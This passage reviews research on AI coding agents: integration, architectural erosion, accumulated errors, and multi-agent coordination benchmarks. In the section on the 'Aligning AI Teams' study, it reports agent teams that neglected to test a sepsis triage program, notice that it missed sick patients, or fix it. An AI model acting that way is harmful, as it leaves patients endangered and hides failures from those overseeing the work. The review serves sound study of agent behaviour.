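Reviewers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: the code was of poor quality (for example, wordy or out of line with the project's conventions), it broke other code, or it didn't solve the problem. The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejected changes had functional faults, not just bad style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were for quality alone. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on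 quality than the Anthropic models.

Only "breaks other code" is an integration failure in the narrow sense. A change that ignores a project's conventions may work now, but the next programmer will notice that it fits badly. Agents had trouble fitting their work in even though the changes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines).

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

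Newer models still fall short on benchmarks that judge quality. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same score on Senior SWE-bench, 34.7%, for solutions that are both correct and in good taste. In an earlier comparison of the last three, Snorkel AI (2026) found that each solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes a stricter benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse it, and Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

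### A separate ability, or more debugging?

Once somebody notices that the clinics' reminders are late, fixing them is ordinary debugging. An agent could trace the message back to the stored time and correct the error in minutes. On this view, a large system just has more bugs of a familiar kind, and agents that are good at fixing bugs will learn to fit their work into it without any new skill.

But a programmer fixing a reported bug already knows that something is wrong, and often roughly where. A programmer who changes how a system stores times gets no such report. They have to realise that the reminders, the invoices and the staff rota might depend on the old format, and look for them before anything fails. The missed modules in *LoLBench* suggest that agents are much weaker at finding such dependencies than at repairing a reported fault.

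Scores of 96% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on *LoLBench* don't settle whether agents can fit their work into a large existing system, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. *LoLBench* has changes over a hundred times as long, vaguer instructions, larger systems and different tests. A proper comparison would keep the agent, scaffold, feature, time limit and system tests the same, and vary only what the agent has to find out about the rest of the system.

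An evaluator could, for instance, have an agent write the reminder feature under three conditions:

- The agent works from a complete description of every other module that the feature affects.
- The agent works in the full system and has to find those modules itself.
- The agent works in the full system and also sees a failing test for each place where the parts disagree.

An agent that fails with the complete description has trouble writing the feature, regardless of the system's size. If it succeeds with the description and with the failing tests, but fails when it has to search, it can repair integration faults but doesn't notice them. If it succeeds only with the complete description, it has trouble debugging across modules. The evaluator could then repeat the test after adding a million lines of unrelated code. A lower score would show that the agent has trouble searching a large codebase,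 since the dependencies would be the same.

The file lists in *LoLBench* come closest to this experiment. They suggest that noticing what a change affects is a large part of integration, and that short bug-fixing tasks hardly test it. That is a reason to measure it separately, whether or not it is a separate ability.

### Scoring the parts and the whole

The simplest score compares an agent's success on the parts with its success on the assembled system. To avoid the problem with *RoadmapBench*'s completion score, an evaluator should test each part outside the agent's own system, by placing it in a correct version of everything else. The useful figure is then

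integration rate = runs where the assembled system also works / runs where every part works separately

Suppose two agents each build the same three-part feature 50 times. Agent A gets all three parts right in 30 runs, and the assembled feature works in 18 of those, so its integration rate is 60%. Agent B gets all three parts right in only 15 runs, but the assembled feature works in 14 of them, so its integration rate is 93%. Agent A finishes more features, but a single pass rate would not show that its parts fit together less reliably.

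Data from Brun and colleagues give a rough comparison with people. Of the merges that version-control software accepted, 91% built and passed their tests. Those merges combined everyday changes, many of them probably unrelated, so the figure would presumably be lower for three closely connected parts.

The rate depends on the quality of the tests. Weak tests for the parts miss ordinary bugs, which later look like integration failures. If the tests for the whole system are weak, they miss real integration failures, just as a test suite that ran only in January would miss the late reminders. An evaluator should also report the share of regression tests that still pass, because an agent can make its own parts fit together while breaking the system around them.

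## Does the structure of a codebase survive long work by agents?

An agent can add a working feature and still leave the code harder to change. Suppose the veterinary clinics' booking system has three layers. The screens show information to the receptionists, the booking rules determine which appointments are possible, and the storage layer reads and writes the database. Screens may call the rules and the rules may call storage, but screens must never call storage directly. An agent that has to display each vet's free slots makes the screen read the database itself. The slots are correct and every test passes. Six months later, the clinics decide to leave ten minutes between operations. A programmer changes the booking rules, which is the proper place, but the screen keeps offering slots that the rules no longer allow.

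One shortcut is easy to repair. Hundreds of them, over years, can leave a system whose real structure nobody knows.

### Why software in use loses its structure

Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, set out his laws of software evolution in 1980. Two of these laws hold that a program people use for real work must keep changing or become less and less useful, and that it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to keep it simple. These are generalisations from a small number of large systems, and Lehman exempted programs whose specification completely settles what counts as correct. The copies in MirrorCode are close to this exempt kind, so even a perfect score there is weak evidence of how a codebase would hold up over years of change.

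In 1992 Dewayne Perry and Alexander Wolf distinguished architectural erosion from drift. Erosion happens when programmers break the architecture's rules, as the agent did when it let a screen read the database. Drift happens when programmers ignore the architecture or can no longer tell what it is. They might put half the logic for cancellation fees in the screens and half in the booking rules because nobody remembers where it belongs. No rule forbids this, but the next programmer has to search both places. Drift leads to erosion, since programmers easily break a rule they can no longer see in the code. Many engineers now use "architectural drift" for both.

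Ward Cunningham, also in 1992, compared quick fixes to borrowing money, which led to the term technical debt. The shortcut on the booking screen saved perhaps an hour. The interest is the extra work each time somebody later has to make a change twice, or makes it once and gets it wrong. Unlike a loan, a shortcut accrues no interest if nobody ever changes that code again.

### Counting broken rules

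Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced a way to measure the gap in 1995, called a reflexion model. Engineers draw the system's main parts and the dependencies they expect between them, then assign each source file to a part. A tool extracts the real dependencies from the code and compares them with the drawing. For the booking system, the result might look like this:

| Dependency | Engineers' model | Calls in the code | Result |
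| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screens call booking rules | Allowed | 42 | Agreement |
| Booking rules call storage | Allowed | 31 | Agreement |
| Screens call storage | Forbidden | 1 | Violation |

The violation is one of 74 calls (1.4%) but also one of only three connections between layers. Anyone comparing agents therefore has to specify whether they are counting calls or connections. The method also reports dependencies that the engineers expected but the tool didn't find.

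Detected violations often go unrepaired. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later. Architects often changed the model instead of the code. The tools also miss dependencies: ten checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in a set of test programs.

Ghimire and Damian applied the same idea to context files, the instructions that developers write for agents to read at the start of each session. They turned 184 dependency rules from these files into automatic checks. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of these stayed broken. An agent in such a project reads a rule in its instructions and then sees code that breaks it. The files were much more accurate about where things are, with real errors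 in only about 2% of the folder and file names.

The researchers also compared 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes). Commits with visible signs of an agent broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the others. These rates are based on only 14 breaks in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Does drift slow people down?

Most engineers would say that a codebase's structure affects productivity and quality, but the evidence is weaker than their confidence suggests. Daniel Sturtevant's 2013 MIT thesis examined one commercial software company and linked greater architectural complexity to productivity losses of up to 50% and three times as many defects. This is a correlation, and the most complex code may also do the hardest job, so it might be slow to change however well it was organized.

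Sjøberg and colleagues (2013) came closer to an experiment by paying six developers to make the same changes to four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. None of 12 "code smells", patterns that programmers regard as signs of bad design, was associated with significantly more effort after the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of changes. Smells inside files differ from broken dependencies between layers, and six developers is a small sample, but the study is a good reason not to treat a high smell count as proof of slower work.

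### Errors that agents inherit from themselves

Several benchmarks now make agents change the same codebase repeatedly. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents did far worse on milestones in sequence than on the same milestones attempted separately. A milestone is a group of related commits with one purpose, which together change about 570 lines on average. An agent receives each milestone only after finishing any others it depends on.

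The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks. If an agent makes 15 of 17 new tests pass but breaks 45 old ones, its recall is 88%, its precision is 25%, and its score is about 40%. The average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones, so a single mistake that stops the program from building can reduce the score to almost zero.

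When agents worked through the milestones in sequence, they kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but precision levelled off because they didn't repair old faults as fast as new ones appeared. No agent fully completed more than about 13% of the milestones, and those were mostly early ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the original causes of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and attributed about 57% of the failure events to ordinary logic errors. Such errors can accumulate in a codebase without any change to its architecture.

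The bug-fixing benchmark *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two. It gives agents chains of bugs that affect overlapping code, and nearly all the chains are three bugs long. The table shows averages for seven models.

| | Starting from correct code | Starting from the agent's own earlier edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bug fixed | 55% | 56% |
| Second bug fixed | 63% | 35% |
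| Third bug fixed | 65% | 22% |
| Whole chain fixed | 20% | 17% |

When agents built on their own earlier edits instead of correct code supplied by the researchers, their success on the third bug fell by two-thirds, but they completed almost as many whole chains. They fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and all three bugs in 17%. In about 5% of chains, they fixed the third bug after missing an earlier one, compared with about 45% when the researchers supplied correct code for the earlier fixes. Agents' earlier failures therefore hurt their later work badly, while the way they had written their successful fixes hurt it only a little.

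In the cases that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, the earlier edit had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In a chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file for that bug. Some of these failures may be unfair, since a later test can depend on details missing from the earlier report. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next raised the average share of bugs fixed by only 0.4 percentage points.

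*SWE-Chain* (2026) uses whole releases as its steps. Its 12 chains contain 155 upgrades across nine Python packages. An agent upgrades a package to the next release, then starts a fresh session and upgrades the resulting code to the release after that. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, while nine pairings of model and scaffold averaged 44.8%. The benchmark doesn't also test the upgrades in isolation, so these scores don't show how much an agent's earlier work hindered later upgrades.

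In one side experiment that bears on structure, Opus 4.7 worked on a chain of releases of the testing tool pytest. It received either a bare description of each problem or one that also covered the expected behaviour and constraints. The fuller description raised its score on new behaviour only from 63% to 66%, but raised its precision from 8% to 88%. At 8%, the agent broke nearly 12 working tests for every new one it passed. The experiment covered only one chain, and a single broken import could account for many of the failures. Still, the result suggests that agents can respect limits they are told about but often fail to work them out for themselves.

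### Code that works but gets worse

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the code itself. Its 36 problems have three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. The agent chooses its own architecture and sees no tests or future requirements. One problem calls for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite.

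The researchers measure structural erosion, which here means complexity that has collected in a few functions, and not broken architectural rules. They use cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" or loop:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 200, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds its next features to the large function until it has 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 64%. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as the agent added a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

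Erosion rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while 473 open-source Python projects averaged 0.34 and 0.19. The gap in verbosity is partly due to the method, because the researchers wrote the list with agents' habits in mind. Erosion is a fairer comparison, although the agents' programs were new and the human projects were mostly established. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as between sampled commits in the human projects, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may not.

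No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all new and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Counting only the new tests, it passed at 28.1% of checkpoints, so in nearly half of those cases something from an earlier checkpoint was broken. Newer models have barely improved on this. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* with 16.3%, or 32 of the 196 checkpoints, against 29 for GPT-5.5.

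### Do quality measures predict failure?

Across the 34 runs on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the correlation between erosion and the share of checkpoints solved is only about −0.2, which is weak evidence that erosion makes later changes fail. GPT-6 Sol has the highest erosion, 0.79, but solved 15.3% of checkpoints, one of the highest shares. One run of GPT-5.4 has the lowest erosion, 0.28, and solved 9.2%. The models differ in too many other ways for these results to settle whether erosion makes later changes fail.

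Orlanski and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse, and GPT-5.3 Codex did the same as before. The instructions may have distracted the agents from getting the program right, which would hide a benefit from cleaner code. The sequences may also be too short for the benefit to appear, since good structure takes effort right away and helps later.

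For now, these static measures (which a tool can calculate without running the program) poorly predict whether an agent's next change will succeed. Failing tests from earlier steps are a much better predictor. An evaluator could test the effect of structure more directly by giving the same agent two programs that behave identically, one tidy and one tangled, and asking it to add the same ten features to each. Any difference in success would then come from the structure.

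### Better notes for the agent

Agents lose what they have learned about a project when a session ends or the scaffold shortens their history. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to remedy this by having the agent keep records outside the conversation. The agent records its current theory of the problem, its findings and decisions, the connections it has found between files, and approaches that have repeatedly failed. Before the agent changes an interface, the scaffold searches for callers, tests and documentation that the change might affect. The agent checks each one and records what it did. If the agent starts rereading the same file, a separate session can search the older records for something it has overlooked.

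The researchers compared this set-up with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both. On 37 chains from ChainSWE, this set-up fixed about five more bugs, raising the share fixed from 35.1% to 39.5%. It left fewer inconsistencies (43 instead of 60), but the agent broke more working tests (23 instead of 16).

Results were better on RefactorBench, where agents reorganise code without changing what it does. The agents passed 95.4% of the checks on related imports, calls and documentation, up from 87.0%. They completed 35.3% of the chains, up from 29.4%, which fits six of 17 chains instead of five. The records seem to help agents finish the related edits a change requires, but agents using them still break other things. The gains are also small enough that repeating the experiment could change them.

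### After teams adopt agents

Benchmarks leave out the people who review an agent's work and clean up after it. He et al. (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and compared them over time with similar projects that hadn't. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) summarizes that study's main results as a 30% rise in warnings from code-analysis tools and a 41% rise in code complexity. He et al. also found that projects sped up only temporarily, and that more warnings and complexity were associated with slower development later. This is some evidence that static measures matter to teams over months, even though they predict little in SlopCodeBench.

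Larsen and Moghaddam looked for the same effect in the architecture. They followed 74 Java projects from six months before to six months after the first visible use of an agent, along with 77 similar projects without one. Open-source developers rarely write down their intended architecture, so the researchers counted architectural smells, such as cycles in which part A depends on part B, B on C, and C on A, so that nobody can change one without considering all three.

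The number of smells hardly changed (up 1.1%, well within chance), while the code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there was more code. Reviewers may have kept the agents' work within the existing structure, or six months may be too short for damage to show. The projects averaged about 45,000 lines, so the result may not hold for much larger systems. This is still the best field evidence on architecture so far, and it doesn't show the decline one might expect from the benchmarks.

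In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues tested whether people can maintain code written with AI help. Most of the 151 participants were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the results without AI. The second group took about as long to extend the code written with AI as the code written without it, with no significant difference. This is reassuring about code that a developer wrote with help and presumably read, but it doesn't cover a 50,000-line system that agents wrote over several months and no person has read.

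### What if agents can just rewrite it?

Much of the case for good structure rests on human limits. Parnas's modules let programmers work without knowing how the rest of the system works. An agent that can read the whole program in a few minutes has less need of this, and a 240-line function doesn't tire it. On this view, drift is not a lasting problem, because another agent could rewrite code that gets too tangled overnight and at little cost.

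It is quite plausible that agents can cope with messy code in a small program, because they can read all of it. The weak link between erosion and success in SlopCodeBench fits this. It is less plausible for a system of a million lines, which is far too long for a model's context window. Being able to read all the code also helps only if agents do so. Agents miss relevant code that they could have read, as they did in LoLBench, and SWE-Milestone found that within each agent framework, models that did more reading and searching tended to score higher.

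A rewrite also needs a way to establish what the program should do. If the clinics' system has a full specification and thorough tests, an agent can replace the code and check the result. Many old systems have neither, and the code is the only record of decisions that nobody remembers. An agent that rewrites such a system from its code will copy the mistakes too. If an earlier agent never made the invoices handle a second time zone, a tidier version of the same code will still get invoices in that zone wrong.

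Being able to rewrite code cheaply helps more with tangled code than with accumulated errors, and the ChainSWE results suggest that accumulated errors are currently the larger problem for agents. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, even though agents were changing a much smaller share of the code. Some of that increase must come from harder requirements and a larger program to read. Only a comparison of tidy and tangled versions of the same program could show how much comes from poor structure.

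## Does dividing a project among many agents help?

A company in a hurry can give a project to twenty agents instead of one. Somebody then has to divide the work and keep the parts consistent, and in human teams this coordination can use up all the time saved.

### Brooks's law and Conway's law

Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, comes from his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, though he also called it an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. He described two costs. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the cost of training rises in proportion to the number of people. The cost of communication can rise faster. If every worker has to coordinate separately with every other, the number of communication paths among n workers is

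n(n−1)/2

A team of five has 10 communication paths between pairs of people, and a team of 50 has 1,225. If each colleague takes up 1% of a programmer's time, programmers in a team of five have 96% of their time left, and the team does the work of 4.8 people. In a team of 50, they have 51% left, and the team does the work of 25.5 people. At that rate, each person added beyond 51 lowers the team's total output.

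Real teams avoid most of these paths by appointing leaders. If 49 programmers talk only to one coordinator, there are 49 paths. But the coordinator then has to understand how all the parts fit together, which is hard for one person.

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1967), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation's designs copy its communication structure. If the veterinary clinics hire one team for bookings and another for reminders, the system will probably have a booking module and a reminder module, even if a single calendar would have served both. Conway later recalled that the Harvard Business Review rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. Brooks named the thesis Conway's law.

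### What slows human teams down

Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, examined two years of changes to telephone-network software in two departments of Lucent. In the first department, a change took about five days when everyone involved worked at one site and 12.7 days when they worked at several. In the second, it took about seven days at one site and 18 across several.

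Distance didn't seem to cause the delay directly. Once the researchers accounted for the number of people, the size of the change and how many modules it touched, changes involving several sites took no longer than single-site changes. The multi-site changes had taken longer mainly because more people worked on them. The researchers found this pattern in 2,227 changes from the first department and confirmed it in 4,974 from the second. This is still a correlation, and a difficult change may both take longer and need more people.

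According to a survey in the first department, some of the time went to waiting for colleagues. Staff waited for information or decisions about twice a month, whether the colleague was at the same site or elsewhere, but the average wait was 0.9 days for someone at the same site and 2.4 days for someone elsewhere.

More communication isn't always better, because many programmers have no need to talk to each other. In *Socio-technical congruence* (2008), Cataldo and Herbsleb, with Kathleen Carley, compared who talked to whom with which code depended on which. Their measure can be written as

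congruence = pairs who needed to coordinate and did / pairs who needed to coordinate

If ten pairs of programmers on the booking system are changing interdependent code and seven of those pairs talk, congruence is 70%. Developers finished changes significantly faster when they talked to the people they needed to coordinate with. But the result depended on how the researchers identified those needs, with direct calls between functions mattering much less than a history of files changing together. An agent that reads all the current code will see the calls, but it would have to study the project's history to find which files have changed together.

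The structure of the organisation that writes software also predicts its defects. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied the 3,404 compiled components of Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. For each component, they calculated eight organisational measures, such as how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had left the company, and the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made most of the edits. They used these measures, and separately more common measures of the code, to predict which components would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

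| Basis of the prediction | Flagged components that were failure-prone | Failure-prone components that were flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | 86% | 84% |
| Amount of code changed | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
| Dependencies | 74% | 70% |
| Share of code that tests run | 84% | 54% |
| Bugs found before release | 74% | 63% |

The organisational measures did best, but they don't measure only organisation, since a component that many engineers edited many times may have been hard to get right. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) found a negligible difference in failures between Vista components built at one site and those built at several, and the difference shrank further after accounting for the number of developers. As at Lucent, the number of people seems to matter more than the distance between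 them.

### Sub-agents on long coding tasks

Coding agents can now start sub-agents that each take on part of a task. Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, once with sub-agents allowed and once without. The agents decided for themselves whether to start any, how many, and what work to give them. The table shows the share of tasks completed, first alone and then with sub-agents allowed.

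| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

No agent completed any of the 50 ProgramBench tasks, with or without sub-agents. Over all 354 tasks, Codex completed 154 with sub-agents and 146 without, a difference that could easily be chance. With sub-agents, Claude Code fell from 164 to 122 and Kimi Code from 155 to 136, and both declines were statistically significant.

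Sub-agents helped more on larger programs. Averaged over the three agents, they lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero, which has the smallest programs of the four long benchmarks, and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which has the largest. This would make sense if large projects have more work that agents can do separately. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, each agent attempted each task only once in each mode, and Claude Code's gain on LoopsBench amounts to four tasks.

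Agents used between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them, and Codex used 24 million tokens per completed task instead of 7.7 million. Agents also took longer on average with sub-agents. In the 366 cases where an agent completed a task both with and without sub-agents, it was faster with them in only 28%.

One run shows how the time was lost. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. It wrote the shared code first, and after 17 minutes it split the work of writing 22 of the tool's commands among 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two sub-agents had reported back when time ran out. The program compiled, but several commands were missing, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

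Li and colleagues found 804 coordination failures in the runs with sub-agents, and three kinds made up half of them. Agents ran out of time or tokens because they launched too many sub-agents (154 cases), sub-agents stopped before finishing (128), and agents overwrote one another's output (120). Higher time and token limits would probably have prevented many failures of the first two kinds. Giving each agent its own copy of the code, as human programmers normally have, would prevent the overwriting.

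Other failures resembled the integration problems of human teams. In one run, a sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Neither had received a full description of the interface. In another run, 17 sub-agents investigated how a log viewer behaved, but no agent was writing the replacement, which passed none of its 785 tests.

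The researchers also looked at 131 cases where sub-agents had clearly helped. In some, the work was easy to divide. Kimi Code rebuilt a text-extraction package in under eight minutes instead of 12 by writing the main algorithm itself while eight sub-agents handled the supporting files and checks. In others, a second attempt helped. On a game environment called Halite, Codex and a sub-agent each wrote a full replacement, and Codex combined the better parts of both. The combined version passed 292 of 391 tests, while the version Codex wrote alone didn't compile. The researchers chose these cases for their good results, so the cases don't show how often sub-agents help.

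### Pairs of agents on one codebase

Unlike Li and colleagues' study, which had one agent in charge, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of equals. Each of the 652 tasks involves adding two features to the same open-source library, often by changing the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the library, but the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent write both features.

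Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Letting the agents message each other made no significant difference to success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, since agents could agree on who would edit which lines. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where the first message contained a plan, compared with 52% of other runs. But agents that agree on line numbers can still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. In one failed run, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their functions would use.

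Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing and went ahead as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, often because one didn't answer a question. The first cause resembles a problem Curtis and colleagues found among human groups, which understood the system differently from one another.

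In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. With two agents, 68.6% corresponds to an 83% chance per feature, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The actual results were well below that, so the larger groups had additional trouble. But they did better than Brooks's formula might suggest. If each pair of agents independently had a 68.6% chance of working together successfully, three agents (three pairs) would succeed 32% of the time and four agents (six pairs) only 10%.

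*CooperBench* deliberately divides work that a sensible manager would give to one programmer. Its results are good evidence that the tested models coordinated badly when they had to, but weaker evidence against teams of agents in general, partly because both leading models date from 2025.

### When teams beat one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks. In the first kind, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total computation as a single agent, so each member could do less work than an agent working alone.

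The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored 81% higher than a single agent, because its members could look into regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

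On SWE-bench Verified, teams scored between 2% and 15% lower than single agents. That difference is small for a test of 20 tasks per set-up, but Li and colleagues also found no benefit from teams on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Teams have less room to improve on a good single agent, but their coordination overhead stays the same.

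This threshold may not carry over to large software projects. None of the six benchmarks involved building one, and the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. The model did better at a narrower task, correctly predicting the best set-up for 87% of the tasks it hadn't seen. Because the budgets were equal, the study also tests efficiency, and a company that only wants the program sooner might be willing to pay for three times the computation.

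### Who checks the whole system?

Dividing a project can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, since treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. At those prices, catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

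The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only one and five points with two weaker models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

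Even though the sepsis program was small, the project manager divided it into eight modules, one for each programmer, so its structure came from the team, as Conway would have predicted. Each programmer mostly stayed within one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In their experiments, people were slower to help in an emergency when others were present.

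These three behaviours seem to explain most of the gap on the sepsis task. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points. This figure calls for some caution because the Claude model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's result. On the news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

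A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's modules, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a document on what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer responsible for the system's safety, with permission to edit any file. This combination brought teams close to single agents in nearly every case.

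The experiment measured how teams balanced safety against cost, not whether they could finish a large project. But integration faults also appear only when someone runs the whole system, so a similar lapse could easily leave them undetected.

### Do human coordination costs apply to copies of one model?

Copies of one model avoid some of the coordination problems that people have, since they share general knowledge, stay on the project and can answer a message in seconds. On average, 31 engineers worked on each older component of Windows Vista, and only two of them had changed that component in the previous version, Windows Server 2003. A team of agents would not have this turnover. The agents could also read every file, whereas the staff at Lucent waited days for a colleague in another country to explain something.

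A new sub-agent starts with general knowledge, but it has to learn about the project from what the main agent tells it and what it reads for itself. This learning uses tokens, much as training new programmers takes time in Brooks's account. On LoopsBench, Codex used 4.5 times as many tokens with sub-agents, probably partly because they read the same files repeatedly. Even an agent that reads every file can't see what another agent is about to write. The agents in *CooperBench* couldn't see each other's code, but Li and colleagues' agents often shared a folder and still overwrote each other's work.

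A lead agent reduces the number of messages but not the dependencies in the code. On the hardest LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 sub-agents. If every sub-agent had needed to talk to every other, there would have been 8,911 communication paths. If they all report to one lead agent, there are only 134, but that agent then has to fit all the connections between their modules into its limited context window.

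Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor reviewers of each other's work. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information n sources provide when the correlation between their errors is r:

independent sources = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

If r is 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate such a limit for a team of agents from a small pilot. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others pull too. Using different models for different roles should lower the correlation, but the team then loses some of the advantage of thinking alike.

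A single agent can also provide some of the benefits of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing specialised agents with "skills", sets of instructions that one agent selects as needed. The single agent performed almost as well as teams while using far fewer tokens, but it began to choose the wrong skills when it had too many similar ones.

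### A level of autonomy or a cost?

For now, coordination seems mainly to add overhead. A customer who needs a booking system doesn't care how many agents wrote it. If twenty agents produce the same program as one but use three times the tokens, they haven't shown more autonomy. Agents have often done better alone so far, so a yardstick shouldn't rank "can work in a team" above "can work alone".

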